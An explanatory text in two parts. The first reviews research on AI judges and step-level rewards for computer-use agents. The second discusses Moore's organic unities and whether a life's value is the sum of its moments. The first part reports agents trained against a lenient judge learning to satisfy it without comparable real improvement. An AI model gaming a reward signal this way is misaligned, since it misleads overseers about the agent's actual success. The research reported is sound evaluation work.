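A verdict on the whole run doesn't show which step to fix. SeekJudge's trained model also classifies each step, but much less reliably than it judges whole runs. On CUAStepBench it found 33% of the faulty steps, and only 44.5% of the steps it flagged were faulty. For whole runs, it recognised 81% of the successes, and 69% of the runs it passed had succeeded. Finding faulty steps is the harder task, since only about one step in eleven is faulty.

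Wan and colleagues also tried adding each step's own score to its reward, so that training could treat good and bad steps differently. This changed the success rate by −10.0 to +10.3 points across the six settings, with no consistent benefit. Step scores with this many errors may still be useful when averaged, because some of the errors cancel out.

A compromise is to divide the run into meaningful stages. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, use a model to group consecutive actions that serve the same subgoal, such as filling in a form. It rates each action in the context of its group, and each group in the context of the whole task:

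reward(action) = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

An action with a score of 0.8 receives 0.8 if its group contributes fully to the task, but only 0.08 if the group contributes nothing, so a well-executed action receives little if it serves the wrong subgoal.

The researchers compared ways of grouping actions on a benchmark where people had marked important good and bad actions:

| Context for judging an action | Good actions recognised | Bad actions recognised | Overall accuracy |
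|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run as one group | 98.4% | 50.0% | 75.4% |
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 97.3% | 47.0% | 73.4% |
| Groups based on subgoals | 88.5% | 73.2% | 81.2% |

When the model treated the whole run as one group, it approved half of the bad actions. Short fixed windows were no better, so too much context doesn't fully explain the errors. Context that matches the purpose of an action seems to help.

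Agents trained with these rewards completed 34.5% of tasks on average, compared with 30.4% for agents rewarded only for the outcome. Repeated evaluations of the same agent varied by more than 5 points, so the training benefit is less certain than the improvement in finding bad actions.

### Long inputs and generous judges

Reading all the screenshots at once can also let failures through. In the last row of the phone experiment, the model that did this passed every success but also 26 of the 38 failures. The result depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, the same method produced 49 correct verdicts, only one fewer than reading the step descriptions.

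To investigate why long inputs cause errors, Wan and colleagues took 123 runs in which one screenshot was enough to decide whether the agent had succeeded, and always included that screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same run made the model more likely to pass failed runs, and the share of its passes that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. Adding the same amount of meaningless image noise did not have this effect, so the competing content caused the problem, not the length itself.

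Generous judges are especially risky as a source of rewards, because agents learn to produce whatever the judge accepts. When an agent was trained with an earlier evaluator, CUAJudge, its pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to CUAJudge but only 5.1 points according to hand-written rules. With SeekJudge, the increases were 13.7 points according to SeekJudge and 9.5 according to the rules. Errors in the rules could explain some of the difference, but if the agent trained with CUAJudge had really improved that much, its pass rate under the rules should have risen more too.

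A more specific rubric may reduce how often a judge passes failed runs. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) use runs with known outcomes to improve a rubric's text, without changing the model that applies it. On customer-service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed runs with the new rubric and 17.3% with a generic one. That is a reduction of one third, or three runs, though the paper describes it as roughly half as many. The improvement in overall agreement with the true outcomes wasn't statistically significant.

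### Comparing runs without scoring them

Even a perfectly accurate verdict of success or failure discards most of what happened in a run. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, found that about 75% of comparisons between two agents on the same task ended in a tie when only success counted. Giving credit for partial progress reduced ties to about 50%, and also considering when each agent made its progress reduced them to about 35%.

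Suppose agent A completes three quarters of a task by step 4 and finishes at step 12, while agent B reaches three quarters at step 9 and finishes at step 10. One of Diaz's methods ranks B higher because it finished first. Another compares how soon the agents reached each level of progress. A got through the first three quarters sooner and B the last quarter, so A wins by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Both methods break ties by assuming that sooner is better, so they can rank one agent above another when a user who doesn't care about speed would consider them equal.

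The second method can also produce preferences that no score for individual runs could represent. Suppose three runs reach one third, two thirds and all of the task at these steps:

| Run | One third | Two thirds | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

A beats B at two of the three levels, B beats C at two, and C beats A at two. The preferences therefore form a cycle, even though the method applies the same reasonable rule to every pair.

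## Is the value of a whole the sum of the values of its parts?

People whose preferences aren't additive may be making a mistake, as the students who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial probably were. But calling this a mistake assumes that the value of an experience is the sum of the values of its moments, and moral philosophers have disagreed about that for more than a century.

*Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) sets out a simple argument for adding the values of the parts: a human life consists only of its days, so its value should consist only of the values of those days.

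### Moore's organic unities

G. E. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, warned against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole "organic" if its value differs from that sum. His first example is the experience of seeing something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little or no value. Consciousness by itself can't be worth much either, because we are also conscious when we look at a paving stone, and that has hardly any value. Yet Moore thought that seeing a beautiful object is very valuable. If the unseen object is worth 1 and bare consciousness is worth 1, seeing the object might be worth 50.

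A part of such a whole can be indispensable without having any value of its own. Moore compares this to a pair of stones, neither of which is itself two. He also distinguishes a part from a means. Medicine is a means to good health, and if the laws of nature changed so that we could enjoy good health without it, we would lose nothing by giving it up. But consciousness is part of the experience of seeing a beautiful object, so nobody could have that experience without it, whatever the laws of nature were.

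Moore used the principle to answer hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. As Hurka (2003) explains in *Moore in the Middle*, Henry Sidgwick had argued that a world without pleasure would contain nothing of value, so pleasure must be the only good. Moore replied that this doesn't follow, because pleasure might be a necessary part of every valuable whole and still supply only a little of its value.

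### Pleasure in another's pain

Cruelty is a harder case for the view that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose one person's pain has a value of −10 and a spectator's pleasure in it has a value of +5. Adding the values gives −5, which implies that the spectator's pleasure makes the situation better, but most people would say that it makes the situation worse.

To find out whether something is good or bad in itself, apart from its effects, Moore imagined it existing alone. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, he imagines a universe that contains only minds absorbed in cruelty, with no prospect of ever thinking about anything else. He concludes that it would be much worse than no universe at all.

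Moore gives two answers to the objection that we dislike this universe only because of the victims' pain. First, if the amount of pain stays the same, the situation gets worse as the spectators enjoy it more. Second, cruelty seems just as odious if the pain is imaginary. The second answer is especially hard to reconcile with summation, because an imaginary pain can't contribute −10 to the sum. Moore doubted that an emotion has much value apart from its object. But even if the pleasure alone is worth nothing, the whole is bad although neither of its parts is.

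Punishment shows how two bad things might be better than one. *The Ideal* distinguishes the value that arises only from combining the parts, which Moore calls the value of the whole "as a whole", from the total, which he calls its value "on the whole". For example, a crime might have these values:

| | Unpunished | Punished |
|---|---|---|
| Wickedness | −10 | −10 |
| Pain of punishment | | −4 |
| Value of the combination | | +6 |
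| Total | −10 | −8 |

The punishment improves matters because combining it with the wickedness adds more value than the pain takes away. The total is still negative, and Moore saw no reason to think that wickedness and punishment together are ever good.

He reached the same conclusion about compassion. Pity for a person in pain makes the situation less bad, but never good enough to make the pain worth having. He therefore rejected the argument that God permits suffering so that people can respond to it with compassion. Pity for King Lear is different because there is no real pain to subtract.

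### Does the part change, or does the whole add something?

Moore insisted that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. This followed from his view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself. If a cruel spectator's pleasure is the same in itself as a kind one's, both pleasures must have the same value, and the badness of cruelty has to come from how the pleasure combines with the rest of the whole.

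Other philosophers think the value of the part itself changes. Immanuel Kant held that happiness is good only if the person who has it also has a good will, and Christine Korsgaard has defended this conditional view of value. Dancy (2003) argues in *Are there organic unities?* that even intrinsic value can vary with context, because values are essentially linked to reasons. If the spectator's pleasure kept its value, there should be some reason to welcome it, but it is hard to see what that reason could be.

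Hurka shows that the two readings can always agree about totals. Suppose two things are worth 5 each on their own, and together they form a whole worth 15:

| | First part | Second part | The whole as a whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's reading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Conditional reading | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

The same method works for any numbers. If the parts are worth *a* and *b* on their own and the whole is worth *a* + *b* + *c*, Moore assigns *c* to the combination, and a defender of the conditional reading adds *c* to the value of one of the parts. Therefore, no judgment about which situations are better can decide between the two views.

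The two readings still differ on what exactly is good or bad, and so on how we should feel. If a vicious person's suffering is deserved, the conditional reading may imply that the pain has become good, so we should simply be pleased. Hurka thinks this is wrong. In his view, the best response mixes satisfaction that justice is being done with regret about the pain, and since regret makes sense only if the pain is still bad, Moore's reading fits this case better.

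In other cases Hurka prefers the conditional reading. In one example, from Derek Parfit, a person spends years trying to save Venice, and after the person's death these efforts turn out to have saved the city. Many people would say this makes the person's life and work better. Moore would have to assign the extra value to a combination of the work, the later survival of Venice and the causal link between them.

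Hurka's example of whooping cranes shows how artificial Moore's reading can become. Suppose cranes have value, but no number of them could make up for the absence of humanity. Their total value must then stay below some limit, say 100. On the conditional reading, each crane could be worth 10 if it is the only one, 1 if there are 91 and 0.1 if there are 991, for totals of 10, 91 and 99.1. On Moore's reading, each of the 991 cranes is still worth 10, which makes 9,910. The flock as a whole must then have a value of −9,810.9 to bring the total down to 99.1, but nothing about a large flock of cranes seems to justify that negative value.

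A difficulty for the conditional reading is that either part's value could be the one that changes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value*, Mark Schroeder describes Campbell Brown's question of why, when someone enjoys another person's pain, the pleasure becomes bad rather than the pain becoming worse. If the pain is worth −10, the pleasure on its own is worth +5, and the whole is worth −18, we could get that total by changing the pleasure's value to −8 or the pain's to −23. Moore doesn't have to choose, because he assigns the extra −13 to the combination.

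The conditional reading also makes the isolation test unreliable, since a thing may be good alone but bad when combined with other things. And it changes what it means to say that value adds up. In Hurka's example, the values of the parts still add up to the value of the whole (10 + 5 = 15), but we can't tell that the first part is worth 10 without knowing what it is combined with.

### Was the part ever good?

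Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, agrees that pleasure in another's pain is bad but doubts that it is an organic unity. For illustration, he assigns a value of −10 to the state of John's being pleased at Mary's pain. If this state contains John's being pleased, worth +5, and no other part has value, the combination must contribute −15.

A sceptic can look for an overlooked part worth −15. Mary's pain is an obvious candidate, but John may be wrong that she is in pain. Another is John's having an inappropriate emotion. A third is the relation between the pleasure and its object, although W. D. Ross, who accepted organic unities, objected that the way elements fit together isn't a further element. Zimmerman thinks these suggestions deserve investigation, but he himself answers that the +5 was a mistake.

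He argues that the bare state of being pleased has no value, not even a neutral one, because the description leaves out too much. Even a simple hedonist should accept that this is possible. If the value of a pleasure is its duration times its intensity, a pleasure with a duration of 10 and an intensity of 5 is worth 50. But "John is pleased" specifies neither number, so it has no value to calculate, just as a width alone has no area. Likewise, if malicious pleasures are bad and innocent ones are good, a description that leaves out what the pleasure is about is incomplete.

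This also explains how the isolation test can mislead. When we imagine a pleasure existing alone, we imagine a harmless one and judge it to be good. But John's malicious pleasure doesn't contain a harmless pleasure, so we can't infer anything about the value of any part of his state from the fact that a harmless pleasure would be good.

Noah Lemos, who defends Moore's principle, has objected that Zimmerman isn't considering the bare state of being pleased. Zimmerman argues that this state has no value by pointing out that it can belong to an innocent pleasure or a malicious one, and both of those are fuller states. Zimmerman replies that he mentions them only so that we don't confuse being pleased with being harmlessly pleased.

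Lemos also argues that someone's being pleased is preferable to someone's being in pain, even if we know nothing else about either. If so, both bare states must have some value. Zimmerman answers that we prefer the first because of the fuller state it must belong to. This is reasonable if most pleasures are innocent, since the preference is then like a bet on the missing details. But Lemos can reply that the preference doesn't feel like a bet, and neither has a way to settle the matter.

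Compassion is harder for Zimmerman to explain. Suppose Jane is pained by Mary's pain, and this is good. It still seems right to regret that Jane is suffering, so he accepts that her pain is a bad part of a good whole. To keep the value of the whole equal to the sum of the values of its parts, he suggests that another part, Jane's having an appropriate emotion, is good enough to make up for her pain. He admits that he has no argument for this, though he knows of no good argument against it.

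Anyone who accepts the suggestion comes close to conceding Moore's point. Whether Jane's emotion is appropriate depends on how it relates to Mary's pain, and the value of such relations is what Moore added to the values of the parts. If we can count every valuable relation as a further part, the value of a whole will always equal the sum of the values of its parts.

### How to count the parts

Anyone who adds up values must also avoid counting the same thing twice. Zimmerman gives the example of John's being pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar. This state contains his being pleased at her pain while sitting, which contains his being pleased at her pain. All three states are equally bad. If each has a value of −10, adding the values of the two smaller states gives −20, although the whole has a value of only −10.

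Zimmerman's solution is to add only *basic* values. A state has basic value if it has value but none of its parts does. John's being pleased at Mary's pain has negative basic value, while the chair and the cigar add nothing.

Very different theories count as additive under this rule. Zimmerman describes an extreme theory on which only the entire world has value. Every value then depends on everything else, the opposite of Heathwood's picture of separate days. Yet the theory contains no organic unities, because the world's value is the only basic value to add. We therefore learn little from knowing that value is additive unless we also know how large the basic parts are.

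Adding values also makes sense only if the zero point of the scale isn't arbitrary. Suppose two parts are worth 5 each and the whole is worth 10, so the whole equals the sum of its parts. If we raise every value by 1, all the comparisons stay the same, but the parts now add up to 12 and the whole is worth 11. Moore's category of indifferent things, which are neither good nor bad, could supply a non-arbitrary zero point.

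Erik Carlson has examined whether intrinsic value can be measured additively, and Nebel's *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023) studies the same problem for well-being. Lengths add up because we can lay two rods end to end and compare the result with a third. Nebel says that for well-being we would need some natural way of combining its bearers that behaves like laying rods end to end. One proposal he explores is to join segments of a life over time.

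Two rods laid end to end have the same combined length in either order. If a bad decade followed by a good one makes a better life than the reverse, joining segments of a life isn't like joining rods, and we can't use joining to define a scale on which the segments' values add up. We might still get a scale from another source, such as preferences between gambles.

Some values may also be too vague for a single number. If John only imagines Mary's pain, the imagined pain may have no precise intensity. Zimmerman suggests using ranges, which can also be added. For example, a value between −12 and −8 and another between 3 and 5 have a sum between −9 and −3. Lemos doubts that we could assign such ranges correctly. If he is right, Zimmerman would make only the weaker claim that the value of a whole is always in proportion to the values of its parts, even when nobody can add them.

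### Two lives with the same total

A human life is the case that most resembles a trajectory. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) argues that the value of a life is not the sum of the person's well-being at each moment. He compares two lives. One goes from a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, through early struggles, to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to a disastrous middle age and a miserable old age. If we rated well-being at four stages, the first life might be 2, 4, 6, 8 and the second 8, 6, 4, 2. Both add up to 20, but Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better.

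His argument only requires this opinion to be reasonable, not correct, because if well-being were additive, we could reject the opinion without thinking about the lives. The salary survey showed that people often prefer improving sequences, but what they prefer may not be what is better for them.

A defender of the sum can reply that we don't really imagine the totals as equal. Perhaps we assume that adults feel success and misery more intensely than children do, so we give the improving life a larger total without realizing it. Velleman doubts this because, if someone asked us to explain our preference, we would say that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse, not that the best retirement is better than the best childhood.

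Velleman also argues from the way we read biographies. If well-being were additive, every happy year would raise the lowest value the life could end up with, and every unhappy year would lower the highest. After reading about a happy childhood, we would already count fifteen good years toward the value of the subject's life. He says we don't think this way, even though we know how well those years went.

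This argument is weaker than the one from the two lives. Someone who adds up the value of each year can agree that the early years settle very little about the value of the whole life, because the fifty or sixty years still to come can easily outweigh them. Few readers have a firm view about whether a happy childhood permanently adds a small amount to a life's value.

Adding up the parts may also fail for reasons other than order. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, argues that principles opposed to adding sometimes apply within a single life, as they do when we compare benefits to different people. For example, we might think that no number of extra lollipops, however long the life, could compensate someone for years of torture. But if each lollipop has some fixed positive value, enough of them would outweigh the torture in a plain sum.

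### Weights, patterns and stories

Michael Slote had earlier offered a simpler explanation of why an improving life is better, which is that what happens late in life counts for more. In an example that Velleman quotes, one politician spends years without power, gains high office late in life, does great good and dies in office. Another reaches the same office young and achieves as much, but soon loses power forever. Slote thinks the first politician was more fortunate.

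We can write this view as a weighted sum:

value of a life = w₁ × (well-being in period 1) + w₂ × (well-being in period 2) + …

If success in office has a value of 10, and the weights are 1 for a person's thirties and 1.5 for their fifties, early success adds 10 to the value of the life and late success adds 15. The weighted total is still a sum, like a discounted return.

Velleman accepts Slote's judgment about the politicians but not his explanation for it. Suppose a person who knows nothing else about their life can choose to have ten years of political success in their thirties or their fifties. Velleman suspects they wouldn't care which. They would care if they learned that the early success comes just before a collapse, or that the late success comes at the end of a long climb. If so, timing matters mainly because it affects how the success relates to the rest of the life.

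One could capture this with a bonus for improvement. John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter hold that the value of a life depends on the pattern of well-being over time, so two people with the same well-being at every moment have equally good lives. Velleman thinks that even the pattern leaves something out. He imagines two versions of a marriage:

| | First ten years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
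| Version 1 | Unhappy marriage | Divorce, then a happy second marriage |
| Version 2 | Unhappy marriage | The same marriage becomes happy |

We can suppose that the person is equally well off on every day of both versions of the life. In the first, they see the bad years as wasted, and in the second, they see them as the foundation of their later happiness. Velleman prefers the second because the later success redeems the earlier hardship. A formula that uses only daily well-being and its order must give both versions the same value.

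His other examples work the same way. A politician's years of struggle might end with an election victory or a winning lottery ticket. Either could make the politician equally well off, but only the victory shows that the struggle was worthwhile. People also think it is important to learn from a personal tragedy. If well-being were additive, they could make up for the loss just as well by learning something equally valuable from an encyclopedia.

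Velleman concludes that learning from a tragedy changes what it means in the story of the person's life, even though it was just as painful at the time. He rejects the more obvious explanation, that the lesson makes the tragedy useful, because we can't add the usefulness of a means to the value of its end. If we could, we should pursue every goal by the longest possible route and collect extra value at each step.

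Velleman also argues that momentary values don't add up because a judgment about a single moment ignores how it interacts with what comes before and after. Similarly, we can't simply add someone's financial well-being to their physical well-being, because when we judge how well off they are financially, we ignore how their wealth interacts with their health. Velleman therefore concludes that people have two kinds of interest, one in being well off at each moment and another in having a good life, and that neither can be calculated from the other.

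### What separability of times requires

In *The value of living longer*, John Broome defines *separability of times* by two conditions. The first is that we can value how things are at each time without considering any other time. The second is that these values together contain all the information needed to value the whole. Separability resembles the independence axioms for preferences over sequences, but it doesn't by itself require that the values be added.

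Broome rejects separability of times for populations. Suppose two countries each have two people alive at any time, all equally well off. In one country, everybody lives for 80 years. In the other, everybody lives for 40 years, and a new person replaces each one who dies. The countries don't differ at any single moment, so if times were separable, they would have to be equally good. Broome thinks the one with longer lives is clearly better, but the length of a life appears only when we look at several times together.

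Someone could accept that the countries are equally good. Broome calls this view separatism and connects it with an extreme version of Parfit's claim that personal identity doesn't matter. On this view, it makes no difference whether one person lives through an 80-year period or a second person replaces the first halfway through. Broome finds this implausible but concedes that philosophical arguments might support it.

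His example is compatible with adding up the moments within one life, because a longer life already has a larger total if its extra years are good. But we can also apply his two conditions to a single life. A bonus for improvement satisfies both, since we can calculate it from the ordered list of momentary values. Velleman's marriage example doesn't, because its two versions have the same list but different overall values. So if Velleman is right about redemption, even a theory that values a life by the pattern of its momentary values, rather than their plain sum, fails.

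### Moving the difference into the moments

Defenders of the sum can accept that one of these lives is better and explain the difference by what happens at particular moments. Heathwood describes how Fred Feldman's arguments might be used to do this. Improvement and variety usually have good effects. For example, a monotonous life causes boredom, and someone whose life is improving can enjoy looking ahead. If we count these feelings at the moments when they occur, the better life also has the larger total.

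Richard Kraut defends a similar view in a chapter also titled *Well-Being and Time*. He argues that we should judge a life by adding up the good and subtracting the bad, counting every period equally. In his view, how the events fit together as a story matters only when it affects the person's experience.

This reply implies that if two lives really are equally good at every moment, neither is better overall. We could try to test this with a thought experiment in which the person forgets the past every night and never thinks about the future. The person would then feel no pride in having overcome a hard childhood and no sadness about having lost a happy one. If the improving life still seems better, the good effects of improvement can't be the whole explanation. If it no longer does, Feldman's explanation looks right. However, people's intuitions about such a strange life may not be very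 reliable.

Another way to defend the view that a life's value is the sum of the values of its parts is to say that later events change how well off the person was earlier. If a politician finally wins office, perhaps the years of struggle were better than they seemed, because the hopes the politician had then were going to be fulfilled. Some philosophers, including Joel Feinberg, use this idea to explain when death harms a person. They argue that death can make the time before it worse by ensuring that the person's desires will never be fulfilled.

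Velleman finds this hard to believe. When someone full of plans dies suddenly, we don't say that their last years got worse as the plans multiplied. We also don't say that a miserable childhood wasn't so bad because the child's hopes came true thirty years later. We may say that the later years made up for it, but we are then judging the whole life.

If Feinberg is right, the values of the moments still add up to the value of the whole, but we can't value each moment without considering the others. To find out how well off the young politician was at 30, we may have to know what happened at 55. Broome's first condition therefore fails. This is the conditional reading of organic unities applied to time, and it gives up the independence between moments that made the additive view distinctive.

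Broome has a test for moves of this kind, which he calls *dispersing* a value. Anyone can divide the value of a whole among its parts. Suppose we judge that the improving life, with stages worth 2, 4, 6 and 8, is worth 24 instead of 20. We can add the extra 4 points in many ways:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 24 |
| Everything to the last stage | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
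| Everything to the first stage | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 24 |

All three rows have the right total, but we had to know that total before we could fill them in. Broome argues that such a division is pointless unless we can show that the value really belongs to the parts and can assess each part's share independently. He thinks this is possible for equality, because unfairness is bad for the individuals who suffer it, but doubts it is possible for the value of a long life.

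Velleman makes a related point with egg rolls. A second egg roll is usually worth less than the first, so the value of two isn't twice the value of one. But if we define the value of the second as whatever it adds to the value of the first, the two values always add up to the total, as in the telescoping identity.

Attributing the difference to the moments therefore preserves additivity only if we can value the moments without first valuing the life. Feldman's explanation meets this condition when it appeals to boredom or hope, which a person feels at particular times. If someone instead raises the value of a moment just to make the total match their judgment of the life, the sum can fit any judgment, and we can't use it to judge which lives are better.

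Defenders of the version with content have to accept that a politician whose struggle ends in victory and one whose struggle ends with a winning lottery ticket have equally good lives if they are equally well off at every moment. Kraut can add that the election winner will probably feel prouder, but if the lottery winner enjoys the money just as much, Kraut has to concede that the years of struggle were no more wasted in one life than in the other.
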